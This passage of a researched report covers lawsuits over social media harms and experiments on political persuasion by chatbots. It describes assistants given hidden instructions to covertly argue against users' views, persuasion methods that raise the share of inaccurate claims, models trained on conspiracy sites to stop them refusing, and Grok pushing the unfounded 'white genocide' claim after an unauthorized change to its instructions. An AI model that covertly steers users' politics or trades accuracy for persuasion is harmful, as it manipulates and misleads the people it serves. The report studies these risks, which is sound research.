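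Some employees disagreed with that decision. One wrote that the study "does show causal impact on social comparison", according to Carrier Management (2025). Another compared keeping quiet to tobacco companies hiding what they knew about cigarettes. The plaintiffs also allege that Meta told Congress it could not measure whether its products harmed teenage girls, as Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) reports.

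Meta says the method was flawed. Its spokesman Andy Stone described the study as a pilot to test whether researchers could overcome "expectation effects", in which people feel better because they expect to. In a statement that LegalReader quotes, he said Meta stopped the study because the pilot failed to do this. According to Stone, the study showed only that people who believed Facebook was bad for them felt better without it.

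The objection is reasonable, but the same pattern would appear if people knew from experience whether Facebook was bad for them. Suppose quitting improves mood by 4 points among people who thought Facebook harmed them and not at all among the rest. Researchers could not tell from this difference whether the first group felt better because they expected to or because Facebook had been making them unhappy.

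Independent deactivation experiments face the same difficulty, but they are larger and their methods are public. They also found small improvements in mood, so Project Mercury adds little to what is known about Facebook's effects. It matters more as evidence of what Meta knew and whether the company was honest about it, which courts often have to decide.

### The Los Angeles verdict

On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube negligent in a case brought by a 20-year-old woman known as Kaley or KGM. She began using YouTube at six and Instagram a few years later, and said her compulsive use had contributed to depression and a distorted view of her body. The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta responsible for 70%, according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026).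 Meta has appealed, according to the Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026).

Her lawyers showed the jury internal documents about attracting children. One read, "If we wanna win big with teens, we must bring them in as tweens." Meta and Google pointed to abuse recorded in her medical history and said that none of her therapist's notes blamed social media. YouTube's records also showed that she averaged about a minute a day on Shorts, its endless feed of short videos.

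*Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) reports that the judge told jurors to ignore the content of the posts and videos Kaley had seen, because Section 230, a federal law, protects companies from liability for what users post. Her lawyers instead criticized design features such as infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and beauty filters. The verdict therefore provides little evidence about whether a recommendation system harmed her by choosing some posts over others.

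Jurors had to decide whether the companies' negligence was a **substantial factor** in Kaley's problems, which in California means a more than trivial contribution to the harm. They did not have to find that social media was the only or main cause. Ten of the twelve agreed that the negligence was a substantial factor, one more than the law required.

An average effect doesn't show whether a platform harmed a particular person. In Braghieri and colleagues' study, Facebook's arrival at a college raised the number of students with depression from about 25 in 100 to 27. If Facebook caused depression in two of every 100 students and prevented it in none, only 2 of the 27, or about 7%, would not have been depressed without Facebook. The average alone would give a jury little reason to believe any one of the 27 who blamed Facebook for her depression. But a jury also hears when her symptoms began,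 how she used the app and what else was happening in her life.

An app can also harm some people even when its average effect is small. If an app made 20 people in 1,000 depressed and kept 20 others from becoming depressed, its average effect on depression would be zero, even though it had harmed the first 20. The Los Angeles verdict is thus compatible with the small average effects found in experiments. It cannot show how many other users suffered similar harm, especially since Kaley's case was one of thousands and was not chosen at random. The jury also could not observe how she would have fared without the apps, so its finding is a judgement about disputed evidence.

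### What the New Mexico case was about

A day earlier, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading consumers about the safety of its platforms, in breach of state consumer protection law. The case was mainly about child predators on Facebook and Instagram, though news reports often pair the two verdicts. A company can break a consumer protection law by describing a known danger dishonestly, so the verdict is not a measure of how feeds affect young people's mental health.

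According to *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (Jackson, 2026), a judge in the case later ordered changes to Meta's products, some of them similar to those that other states obtained by settlement. In October 2026, another New Mexico case, about Facebook users' privacy and the company's statements about hate speech, led to a $25 billion penalty, which Meta said it would appeal.

### The August 2026 settlement

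On 26 August 2026 Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three US territories. They had accused it of designing Facebook and Instagram to encourage compulsive use by children, misleading the public about the risks, and collecting data from children under 13 without their parents' consent. The agreement came in the second week of a federal trial in Oakland, before Zuckerberg was due to testify. The judge approved it the same day, according to MLex's *Meta settlement with US states over addictive algorithms gets judge's approval* (2026).

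The Maryland Attorney General's *Attorney General Brown Announces Settlement with Big Tech Giant Meta* puts the maximum payment at $17.1 billion. About $5 billion of this depends on TikTok and YouTube (Fortune, 2026), which would have to adopt similar protections and pay matching sums (The Next Web, *Meta is holding back $5.3bn*). Some reports give a total of $18 billion because they include a separate settlement with Texas, which JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) also covers.

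The table gives the main design terms for users under 18, based on The Next Web and the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026).

| Feature | What the settlement requires |
|---|---|
| Time on Facebook and Instagram | Two hours a day in total, unless a parent lifts the limit |
| Night-time use | No access from midnight to 6 a.m., unless a parent lifts the block |
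| Notifications | Muted overnight and during school hours, with some exceptions |
| Like counts | Hidden |
| Feed | A non-personalized option, which the teenager can choose or a parent can require |
| Autoplay | The teenager can turn it off, or a parent can require this |

The time limits apply automatically, but Meta can keep showing a personalized feed to any teenager who does not choose the alternative. Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat of New York University told Jackson that few users change default settings, and that the alternative covers only the home feed. She would have preferred to let users choose which topics and people they see more of in their feeds. Trial evidence supports her doubt about optional tools. The states accused Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, of publicly promoting a feature that reminded teenagers to take a break, although few of them used it.

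Meta must also hide like counts, as it did in Project Daisy. Meta's test suggests this may make likes matter less to teenagers without changing their general well-being much. The effects of the settlement's changes will be hard to separate, because Meta is changing several features together and the settlement covers nearly every state. Researchers could compare users just under 18 with those just over 18, as Barnes and colleagues did around Australia's age limit. The settlement also creates a research foundation, which will receive data from users who consent.

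Meta admitted no wrongdoing, and the settlement does not prove that its products harmed a particular child or that they harm children on average. Even a company almost certain of winning might settle to avoid a small risk of an enormous loss. Meta said in a court filing that penalties could reach $1.4 trillion, although legal experts thought such a sum very unlikely. The settlement's maximum is about 1.2% of that amount. Settling also kept further internal evidence from coming out at trial. The states gained money and design changes without the risk of losing. Calvert (2026) notes in *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* that neither side in a settlement gets everything it wants.

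### The October settlement

The second Los Angeles trial was to test claims by two teenagers, S.J. and K.D.B., who blamed social media for problems including depression and disordered eating. Meta settled with S.J. days before the trial and with K.D.B. on 30 October, after jury selection had begun. Both teenagers had already settled with TikTok and YouTube, so Snap, the owner of Snapchat, was the only remaining defendant, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial* (2026).

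Two other teenagers whose cases had been chosen for trial either settled or dropped their claims, and the first school district chosen settled with all the companies. The cases that reach a verdict are therefore a poor sample for judging how often social media harms people. Companies have most reason to settle when the evidence against them is strong, and plaintiffs with weak evidence may drop their claims.

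### The European Union's proceedings

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce serious risks from their services, including risks to children and to users' well-being. They must also offer at least one recommendation option that does not rely on profiling the user. European regulators can enforce these rules without proving that a platform harmed a particular person, and the European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

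The Commission opened proceedings against TikTok in February 2024 and against Meta that May, partly over addictive design and feeds that might draw children into increasingly harmful content. In January 2026 it extended an investigation of X to cover the platform's move to a recommendation system based on Grok. The next month it reached the preliminary view that TikTok's design broke the law. It objected to infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and highly personalized recommendations, and said TikTok had not adequately assessed how these might harm users. TikTok rejected the findings. In July 2026 the Commission escalated its investigation of Meta over addictive design, according to The Next Web.

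A preliminary finding is an accusation that the company can answer before the Commission decides. Even a final decision against TikTok could be based on its failure to assess or reduce a risk, without estimating how many people its feed had harmed. The same law may eventually produce better evidence, because since October 2025 it has allowed approved researchers to request non-public data from the largest platforms. They therefore need not rely only on what whistleblowers and lawyers uncover.

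## Controlled experiments on persuasion by chatbots

Researchers can study chatbots without a company's help by paying for access to the models the public uses. Their experiments show that a chatbot told to persuade people can change opinions more than a campaign advert or a skilled human debater. The experiments reveal much less about what happens when people use chatbots in everyday life.

### How the experiments work

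Participants first rate their agreement with a statement, usually from 0 to 100. Researchers then randomly assign them either to talk to a chatbot that argues for a particular position or to join a control group, which has no conversation or a neutral one about something like recycling. Afterwards, everyone rates the statement again. If average agreement rises from 40 to 52 in the first group and from 40 to 42 in the control group, the chatbot's effect is 10 points.

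*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) is the largest study of this kind. It tested 19 models on 76,977 UK adults and 707 political issues. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and the leading models of the time moved opinions by about 10 points. A month after talking to one of them, GPT-4o, people retained 36% to 42% of the initial change.

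Chatbots can also persuade without a conversation. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 4,829 people, in which messages written by language models changed attitudes even on polarized subjects such as an assault weapons ban. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, a 200-word message by GPT-4.5 moved opinions by 6.9 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them 3.6 points more than the message did. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for interactive or tailored messages over a generic one, but the study was smaller and could more easily have missed a difference of this size.

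### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

Hackenburg and colleagues varied the model's size, training and instructions, and whether it received information about the user. A model trained with ten times as much computing power was about 1.6 points more persuasive. Giving the model personal information, such as the user's age, party and reasons for their opinion, added only 0.4 points. This is evidence against the fear that chatbots persuade mainly by exploiting personal data, although a chatbot with access to years of conversations would have far more information about its user.

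Instructions and later training mattered more. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than telling it only to be as persuasive as possible (10.6 points compared with 8.3). It also worked better than prompts based on storytelling or appeals to the user's moral values.

Training after a model's initial development raised persuasion by up to 51%. The most effective method used a reward model, a second model trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the reward model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This method made a small model that can run on a laptop at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Restricting access to the largest models would therefore not stop a determined campaign from building a persuasive chatbot.

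The researchers also trained models to imitate conversations that had already persuaded people, but this added almost nothing. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite with 835 Americans who read arguments. Training the model to imitate persuasive arguments increased its effect by 0.30 standard deviations, and then training it to prefer the better of two arguments added nothing. Dalmiere's team had previously trained the model on conspiracy websites to stop it refusing requests. Imitation may mainly help models that do not already argue well.

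### The trade-off between persuasion and accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues counted the factual claims in more than 91,000 conversations. They checked the claims using a language model with web search, after testing its ratings against those of professional fact-checkers. Chatbots that made more claims were more persuasive, by about 0.3 points per additional claim.

Most claims (81%) were accurate, but the methods that made chatbots more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

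| Change | Effect on persuasion (points) | Change in share of accurate claims (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Prompt to supply facts and evidence | +2.3 | −16 (for the newer GPT-4o) |
| Reward model, on open models | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Imitating persuasive conversations | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |

False claims do not seem to make the chatbots persuasive. When the researchers told one model to use invented information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A more likely explanation for them is that a model instructed to produce many facts runs short of accurate ones.

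The researchers estimated that a chatbot using the most persuasive combination of methods would move opinions by 16 points on average, and by 26 points among people who initially disagreed. It would make 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% for the average version. Listeners would hear roughly seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of one.

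People are poor at noticing a persuader's false claims. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a study of conversations with chatbots and humans, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found almost no relationship between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and the listener's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with listeners feeling they had learned a lot. Accuracy varied widely between models, and some were more accurate than the human persuaders, so developers can probably reduce the trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy.

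Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, found that conversations with a chatbot weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories. In 2026, Costello and colleagues reported that chatbots could also persuade people to believe such theories.

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, studied more ordinary errors. They recruited 2,144 Americans who held an economic belief that most academic economists reject, for example that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT, instructed to argue truthfully for the economists' view, reduced agreement with these beliefs by 1.2 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Of the people who had held the belief strongly, 34% abandoned it completely. Some of this change might have occurred without the chatbot, because the researchers selected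 people with high initial scores, some of which would have fallen by chance. But the size of the change suggests that the chatbot corrected many people.

### Persuading voters

Candidates are harder to argue for than policies. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments run before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Each participant talked to a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates. Among 2,306 Americans, support for the chatbot's candidate rose by about 2 to 3 points out of 100, and roughly a third of the effect remained a month later, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025). A chatbot that discussed a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs had an effect of more than 10 points, probably because people had weaker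 opinions about the measure than about Donald Trump.

Lin and colleagues also asked how people would vote if the election were held that day. The table compares people whose chatbot supported a candidate with people whose chatbot supported the opponent, so each figure includes the influence of both chatbots. The Canadian and Polish figures are for chatbots that could use facts and evidence.

| Candidate | Difference in share who would vote for them (percentage points) |
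|---|---|
| Kamala Harris, United States | 3.1 |
| Donald Trump, United States | 2.2 |
| Mark Carney, Canada | 8.4 |
| Pierre Poilievre, Canada | 9.8 |
| Rafał Trzaskowski, Poland | 9.5 |
| Karol Nawrocki, Poland | 6.3 |

Chatbots again seemed to be more persuasive when they could use evidence, at least for some candidates. The share of Canadians intending to vote for Poilievre rose by 7.2 percentage points after they talked to a chatbot that could use evidence in his favour, but by only 2.5 points when the researchers told the chatbot to avoid evidence. They found no such difference for Carney. Telling a chatbot to avoid evidence may also make its arguments worse in other ways, so the comparison may not isolate the effect of evidence.

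In all three countries, chatbots made more inaccurate claims when they supported the right-wing candidate, despite instructions to stick to the facts. Vargiu and Nai suggest that this reflects imbalances in the information the models contain. Or the chatbots may have repeated the candidates' own arguments, some of which were less accurate than others. Six candidates are too few to show whether chatbots are generally less accurate when they argue for the right.

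### Chatbots against adverts and human experts

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared chatbots with campaign videos of 30 to 60 seconds in two experiments with a total of 19,145 people. One issue was whether illegal immigrants should pay the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. A video raised support by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3 on average. On the minimum wage, the chatbots' average effect was 13.6 points. The researchers used an earlier experiment to estimate the video's effect at 5.9 points, because a technical fault had left the screen blank in their own.

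That earlier experiment, with older models, found no significant difference between chatbots and adverts. The new result suggests that models have improved, but a conversation also takes more time than an advert. The typical chatbot wrote over 600 words. A campaign can show a short video to people who would never agree to such a conversation, so an advert could still do more for it overall.

The second experiment compared four models released in 2025. The researchers gave each model either a plain instruction to persuade or a prompt calling for facts and evidence, taken from Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 study. The table shows the effect on support for the chatbot's position, in percentage points.

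| Model | Plain prompt | Information prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

Claude was the most persuasive model on average across the plain and information prompts, but GPT-5 was the most persuasive with the plain prompt, so the ranking of models depends on their instructions. The figures are uncertain by 5 points or more in either direction, but an older GPT model also did worse with the information prompt in the first experiment.

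Chen and colleagues analyzed the transcripts and found that citing sources and numbers had no significant association with changes of opinion, while urging the user to act, for example by calling a politician, was strongly associated with them. This complicates the theory that chatbots persuade by supplying information. However, the change of opinion could have led to the urging, because a chatbot may suggest action only once the user has begun to agree.

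Hackenburg and colleagues compared chatbots with skilled people by having both argue by text with members of the public, who were not told which they were talking to. The human persuaders could win up to £1,000. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing.

| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | Chatbots' lead (points) |
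|---|---|---|
| Ordinary participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the chatbot and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They wrote longer messages afterwards, but the improvement in their results was not statistically significant.

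The chatbots' main advantage was speed. They wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the chatbots to the debaters' length and pace, the chatbots made about 12 factual claims per conversation, down from about 37, and were no more persuasive than the coached debaters. The result may not apply to speech, where nobody can say 300 words in a second, or to persuasion by a friend or doctor whom the listener already trusts.

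When the researchers surveyed participants again 5 to 10 months later, the chatbots' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The chatbots' remaining effect is evidence that participants had not merely given the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

### From opinions to actions

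*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 UK adults in which chatbots encouraged people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear weapons and child poverty. Signing required a name and email address. The chatbots raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

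In the second experiment, which compared eight strategies, the chatbots that changed opinions most were not the ones that gained the most signatures. Supplying information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst for producing signatures (16.2 percentage points). A chatbot that could combine all the strategies gained the most signatures (23.7), followed by one that helped people plan when and how they would act (21.2). All eight strategies worked fairly well, so their effects on signatures varied little, and a moderate relationship between changing opinions and gaining signatures could have gone undetected.

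Opinions changed mainly among people who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who did. A chatbot can therefore increase political activity without changing many minds. The trade-off between persuasion and accuracy may matter less to a campaign that wants signatures, because it has less reason to fill its messages with doubtful claims.

In the comparison with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues also gave people £1 and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. A chatbot raised the average donation by 21p, compared with 7p for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. Giving away part of a small bonus is much easier than changing one's vote or making a regular donation.

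### Warnings and perceived bias

Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested whether warning people helps them resist persuasion by a chatbot. Some participants read a short warning that a chatbot can be instructed to persuade and may present information selectively. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, warnings reduced changes of opinion by 48% (uncertainty range 37% to 59%). Also telling people which side the chatbot would take made no significant further difference. The warnings did not significantly reduce trust in AI.

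The same defence can also keep people from correcting mistaken beliefs. Before the conversations about economics, DiGiuseppe and Robison told some participants that ChatGPT was biased against their political party. The strongest version of this message, which included a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive with a politician from the opposing party, reduced the correction of participants' beliefs by 28%. Among people with strong beliefs, 22% of those who saw this version fully abandoned them, compared with 34% of those who saw no message. Participants also argued back more and became less willing to use AI to challenge their opinions.

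A useful warning would make people more sceptical of misleading arguments than of sound ones. Neither study shows that its warning did this. Suppose a chatbot makes people 10 points more accurate on one issue and 10 points less accurate on another. A warning that halves both effects prevents 5 points of harm but also removes 5 points of benefit. Such a warning would still be worthwhile on a chatbot known to mislead, but less so on an honest one.

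Warnings may also work differently for writing assistants, which suggest words instead of arguing with the user. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked people to write about whether social media is good for society and gave some of them an assistant that favoured one side. The assistant influenced both what they wrote and the opinions they later gave in a survey. Someone who accepts a suggested sentence may regard the argument as her own, and so may not recognize it as the persuasion a warning describes.

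### Why large effects may say little about ordinary use

In most of these experiments, researchers paid people to take part and chose the topic. Outside an experiment, people can close the window, change the subject or never mention politics. Participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 study could stop after two turns without losing their fixed payment, yet they averaged seven. This suggests that some people enjoy discussing politics with a chatbot, although these participants had already agreed to take a paid survey.

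The effect on a whole electorate depends on how many people have such a conversation. Suppose a campaign's chatbot moves people by 10 points, but only 2% of voters would talk to it without being paid. The average voter then moves by 0.2 points. An advert that moves its viewers by half a point and reaches 60% of voters moves the average voter by 0.3 points. Rival campaigns can also build chatbots, and the chatbots' effects would partly cancel out.

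The chatbots in these experiments were also instructed to persuade, whereas an ordinary chatbot usually has no instruction to favour a side. The experiments therefore measure how persuasive a chatbot can be when someone sets it up to persuade, not how it affects people by default. An eight-week field experiment on everyday use has tested the default effect more directly.

Ordinary use could still produce larger effects in some respects. The effect of a single conversation fades, but people may return to the same chatbot hundreds of times, and nobody has established whether the effects of repeated persuasion accumulate. People may also be less guarded when they ask an assistant a factual question, because nothing warns them that it might try to persuade them, whereas participants in Lin and colleagues' election experiments knew that the chatbot would, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial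 intelligence* (2025). If a company or government had secretly set up that assistant to favour one side, each conversation might influence its user more than an openly persuasive one would.

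## Political persuasion in everyday chatbot use

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested how much a secretly slanted assistant could change the politics of people using it for their own purposes.

### An assistant with a hidden instruction

The researchers built their own assistant, which ran on two existing models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and offered web search and voice conversations. They recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota by email and paid them for four weeks to try it on tasks such as planning a trip. In August 2026 they randomly assigned 3,160 of these people to one of three groups for the next eight weeks:

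- 1,422 people had an assistant with a hidden instruction to argue against their existing view on universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment to everyone with no conditions.
- 1,106 people had the ordinary assistant.
- 632 people had the ordinary assistant and then, in the final survey, one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view on UBI.

Participants earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations, on any subject. Under a hidden instruction, the assistant could bring up UBI only when a conversation already touched on a topic such as jobs, taxes or automation, and then only once, in a sentence or two. Velez and colleagues chose UBI because few Americans have firm opinions about it and many everyday questions lead naturally to it.

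The table compares each kind of persuasion with the ordinary assistant. Positive figures for opinions mean people moved towards the side the chatbot argued for.

| Outcome | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One openly persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion of UBI (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Opinion of UBI (points on a five-point scale) | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Support for $1,500 a month, as a yes/no vote (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |
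| Feeling that the chatbot was trying to persuade (standard deviations) | 0.13 | 1.55 |
| Feeling that the chatbot was biased (standard deviations) | 0.12 | 1.28 |

One open conversation therefore changed opinions about ten times as much as eight weeks of hidden persuasion. The hidden effect is barely distinguishable from zero (95% confidence interval 0 to 0.069). It is statistically significant because the researchers had planned to test for movement in one direction only, and a test for movement in either direction would have been borderline. The estimate for the yes/no vote is even less certain. The effect could be as high as 3.7 points, or as much as 1.6 points in the opposite direction.

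Everyone in the experiment had an assistant, so these figures measure only what the hidden instruction added and exclude any influence an ordinary assistant has on its users' politics.

### Why hidden persuasion had so little effect

Velez and colleagues had expected nearly everyone in the hidden-persuasion group to encounter universal basic income (UBI), but after five weeks only a third had. The researchers then added an economics story to the daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page for users in all three groups. Even so, 40% of the hidden-persuasion group never saw the assistant mention UBI, and it came up in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

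Most other political subjects would have come up less often. Economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations on the platform and everyday questions about money and work in 4.5%, compared with 0.7% for the war in Iran, 0.3% for immigration and 0.04% for abortion. People in the hidden-persuasion group averaged about 65 conversations each. At that rate, at most one user in 40 would have raised abortion.

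The researchers could estimate how much of the weak result came from this rarity. The hidden instruction raised the share of people who had at least one conversation in which the assistant argued its assigned side by 51 percentage points. (This is lower than 60% mainly because some mentions of UBI did not clearly argue that side.) If the instruction affected only those people, the average effect of 0.034 came from about half the group, and the effect on each of them was about twice as large:

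0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

This figure is only about a fifth of the 0.36 for the open conversation, so rarity is not the whole explanation. Most people who heard the assistant's argument were also not much moved by it.

One likely reason is that they read so little about UBI. In a typical conversation, the sentences that named it totalled about 54 words with the hidden persuader and 212 with the open one. Timing also matters, because the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation as soon as it ended, whereas a user might have read the assistant's remark about UBI weeks before the survey. Among people who had a conversation that could have led to UBI within 24 hours of the survey, the adjusted effect was 0.14, or about two-fifths of 0.36. The researchers did not randomly assign people to have such a conversation, so this comparison is only suggestive. Velez and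 colleagues also cancelled a second survey planned for four weeks later, so they don't know how much of the 0.36 would have lasted. In Hackenburg and colleagues' comparison with human experts, most of the chatbots' effect had disappeared after some months.

An earlier test on the same platform supports the idea that a hidden instruction works better when people are already discussing the subject. During the four preparatory weeks, the researchers paid participants to talk to the assistant about social media. The assistant had a hidden instruction to argue to some participants that social media is good for mental health, and an instruction to give the rest a balanced account. The one-sided version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, five times the effect of hidden persuasion about UBI. The effect fell to 0.10 after three weeks and was indistinguishable from zero in the final survey,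 about nine weeks after the test.

Repeated persuasion showed no sign of adding up. The effect did not grow from week to week. The researchers also used people's earlier conversations to predict who would give the assistant the most openings to mention UBI. The top third had an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the bottom third, but their opinions did not change more than the bottom third's. Even the top third averaged only about two brief remarks in eight weeks, however, and someone who discusses politics with a chatbot every day for years might respond differently.

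### What a determined company could do

A company could instruct its assistant to raise politics more often or argue harder, but users might notice. Even the cautious version made people slightly more likely to call the assistant biased, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it (both by 0.11 standard deviations). Velez and colleagues conclude that covert persuasion could drive customers away. The evidence is fairly weak, because these differences were only just significant and people in the hidden-persuasion group sent about as many messages as everyone else. But participants were paid to keep talking, so any wish to leave might not have shown up in their behaviour.

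Several features of the experiment probably made persuasion easier than usual. Opinions about UBI are weakly held, and the researchers expect smaller effects on a polarized issue or in a prominent election. They also paid people to use the assistant and steered them towards economic topics.

Other features of the study worked against persuasion. The researchers changed only the assistant's instructions and did not train it to persuade, although such training made chatbots considerably more persuasive in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. Participants had used the assistant for only a few weeks, and the consent form had warned them that they might see persuasive material. The 4,423 participants, enrolled from 4.97 million invited voters, were also more Democratic and more politically engaged than voters in general.

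### How often people ask chatbots about politics

Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analyses 250,000 conversations with its chatbot, Claude, and shows how often people discuss politics when they aren't being paid to talk. In one week of September 2026, about 5.75% of US conversations touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and about 0.51% were about elections or voting. Users asked whom or what to vote for in only 0.01% of conversations.

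The share of US conversations about politics and elections rose steeply as the vote approached. On Election Day in November, about 10% touched on politics and more than 5% were about elections or voting, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). Most people still wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood.

Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* gives a much lower figure for April and May. Politics made up about 0.5% of US conversations and ranked 66th of 189 topics, level with home furnishing. The paper defines politics more narrowly, so the difference does not show that political use grew tenfold by September. Only 3% of the political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation. In eight states that held primaries in May, the political share rose by about 20% relative to states that voted later.

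Political conversations can involve many voters even if they are a small share of chatbot use. Suppose 100 people each have 50 conversations with a chatbot in the month before an election, and 15 of them ask about the election once. Then 15% of the people have consulted a chatbot about the election, though only 0.3% of the conversations were about it. In a May 2026 poll of 1,892 registered voters, 15% said they planned to seek political information from chatbots, according to Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*. Many more were likely to see AI-written answers in Google Search without looking for them.

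*Who should I vote for?* (2026), a New York Times story published in The Philadelphia Inquirer, describes how some voters got advice from chatbots that companies had trained to avoid giving political opinions. Mia Taylor, a Democrat in Los Angeles, photographed her ballot and asked Claude whom to vote for. Claude declined, but when she then asked for links to progressive groups and for strategic options, it advised her to vote for the incumbent mayor, Karen Bass, to help keep out a Republican. A Maryland voter said he had spent about 20 hours preparing to vote in the previous election and one hour when he used Claude.

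Claude's advice served a goal Taylor had stated herself, so it did not obviously steer her. The psychologist David Rand, who has run many of the persuasion experiments, used a chatbot to choose candidates in a school board election and was happy with the result. But he told the newspaper that chatbots tend to mirror their users' biases. Velez argued that it also matters what voters would do without chatbots, since few would spend hours researching minor offices.

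A slanted chatbot may have the most influence in these minor contests. Anthropic found that people were much more likely to ask for help deciding in judicial races and on ballot measures than in prominent contests. A voter who has never heard of either judge has no opinion for the chatbot to overcome. If 4% of voters in such a race followed a chatbot that always recommended the same candidate, and would otherwise have split evenly, that candidate's lead would grow by 4 percentage points. The UBI experiment provides little evidence about this situation, because its participants already had a view and had not asked for a recommendation.

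### Grok in May 2025

The best-known case of a chatbot pushing a political claim on its users involved Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI. For several hours on 14 May 2025, Grok kept bringing up "white genocide", the unfounded claim that white South Africans are victims of a genocide. When a baseball podcast's account asked about a player's statistics, Grok gave them and then began discussing attacks on white farmers, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025).

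Grok told one user that its creators at xAI had instructed it to address a political topic, according to an AFP report on SpaceDaily. A chatbot's explanation of its own behaviour is often unreliable, but xAI confirmed that someone had changed Grok's instructions at about 3:15 that morning to require a particular response on the topic. The company called the change unauthorized and promised to publish Grok's instructions, tighten its review of changes and have staff monitor the chatbot around the clock. xAI had also blamed an unauthorized change for an incident in February, according to The Decoder (2025).

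Users noticed quickly because the remarks had nothing to do with their questions and because Grok was replying in public on X, where anyone could compare its answers. Steering would probably be harder to notice if an assistant slipped a relevant sentence into private conversations. Clumsy attempts are the most likely to become known, so Grok's failure does little to show that steering usually gets caught.

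Velez and colleagues suggest that outsiders could detect subtler steering by regularly sending chatbots the same questions and checking whether the answers become more political. Anthropic has published a test of political even-handedness that others can run. A model scores badly if, for example, it defends one position at length and gives the opposing one a single sentence. Two of Anthropic's models scored 95% and 96%, according to the company's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026). Such a test can detect one-sided answers, but it does not measure their effect on users. An assistant with a lot of information about a user may also answer differently from one tested without it.

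Publishing a chatbot's instructions, as xAI did, would reveal a change like the one in May, but not a slant that came from training.

### Attempts to change chatbots' answers from outside

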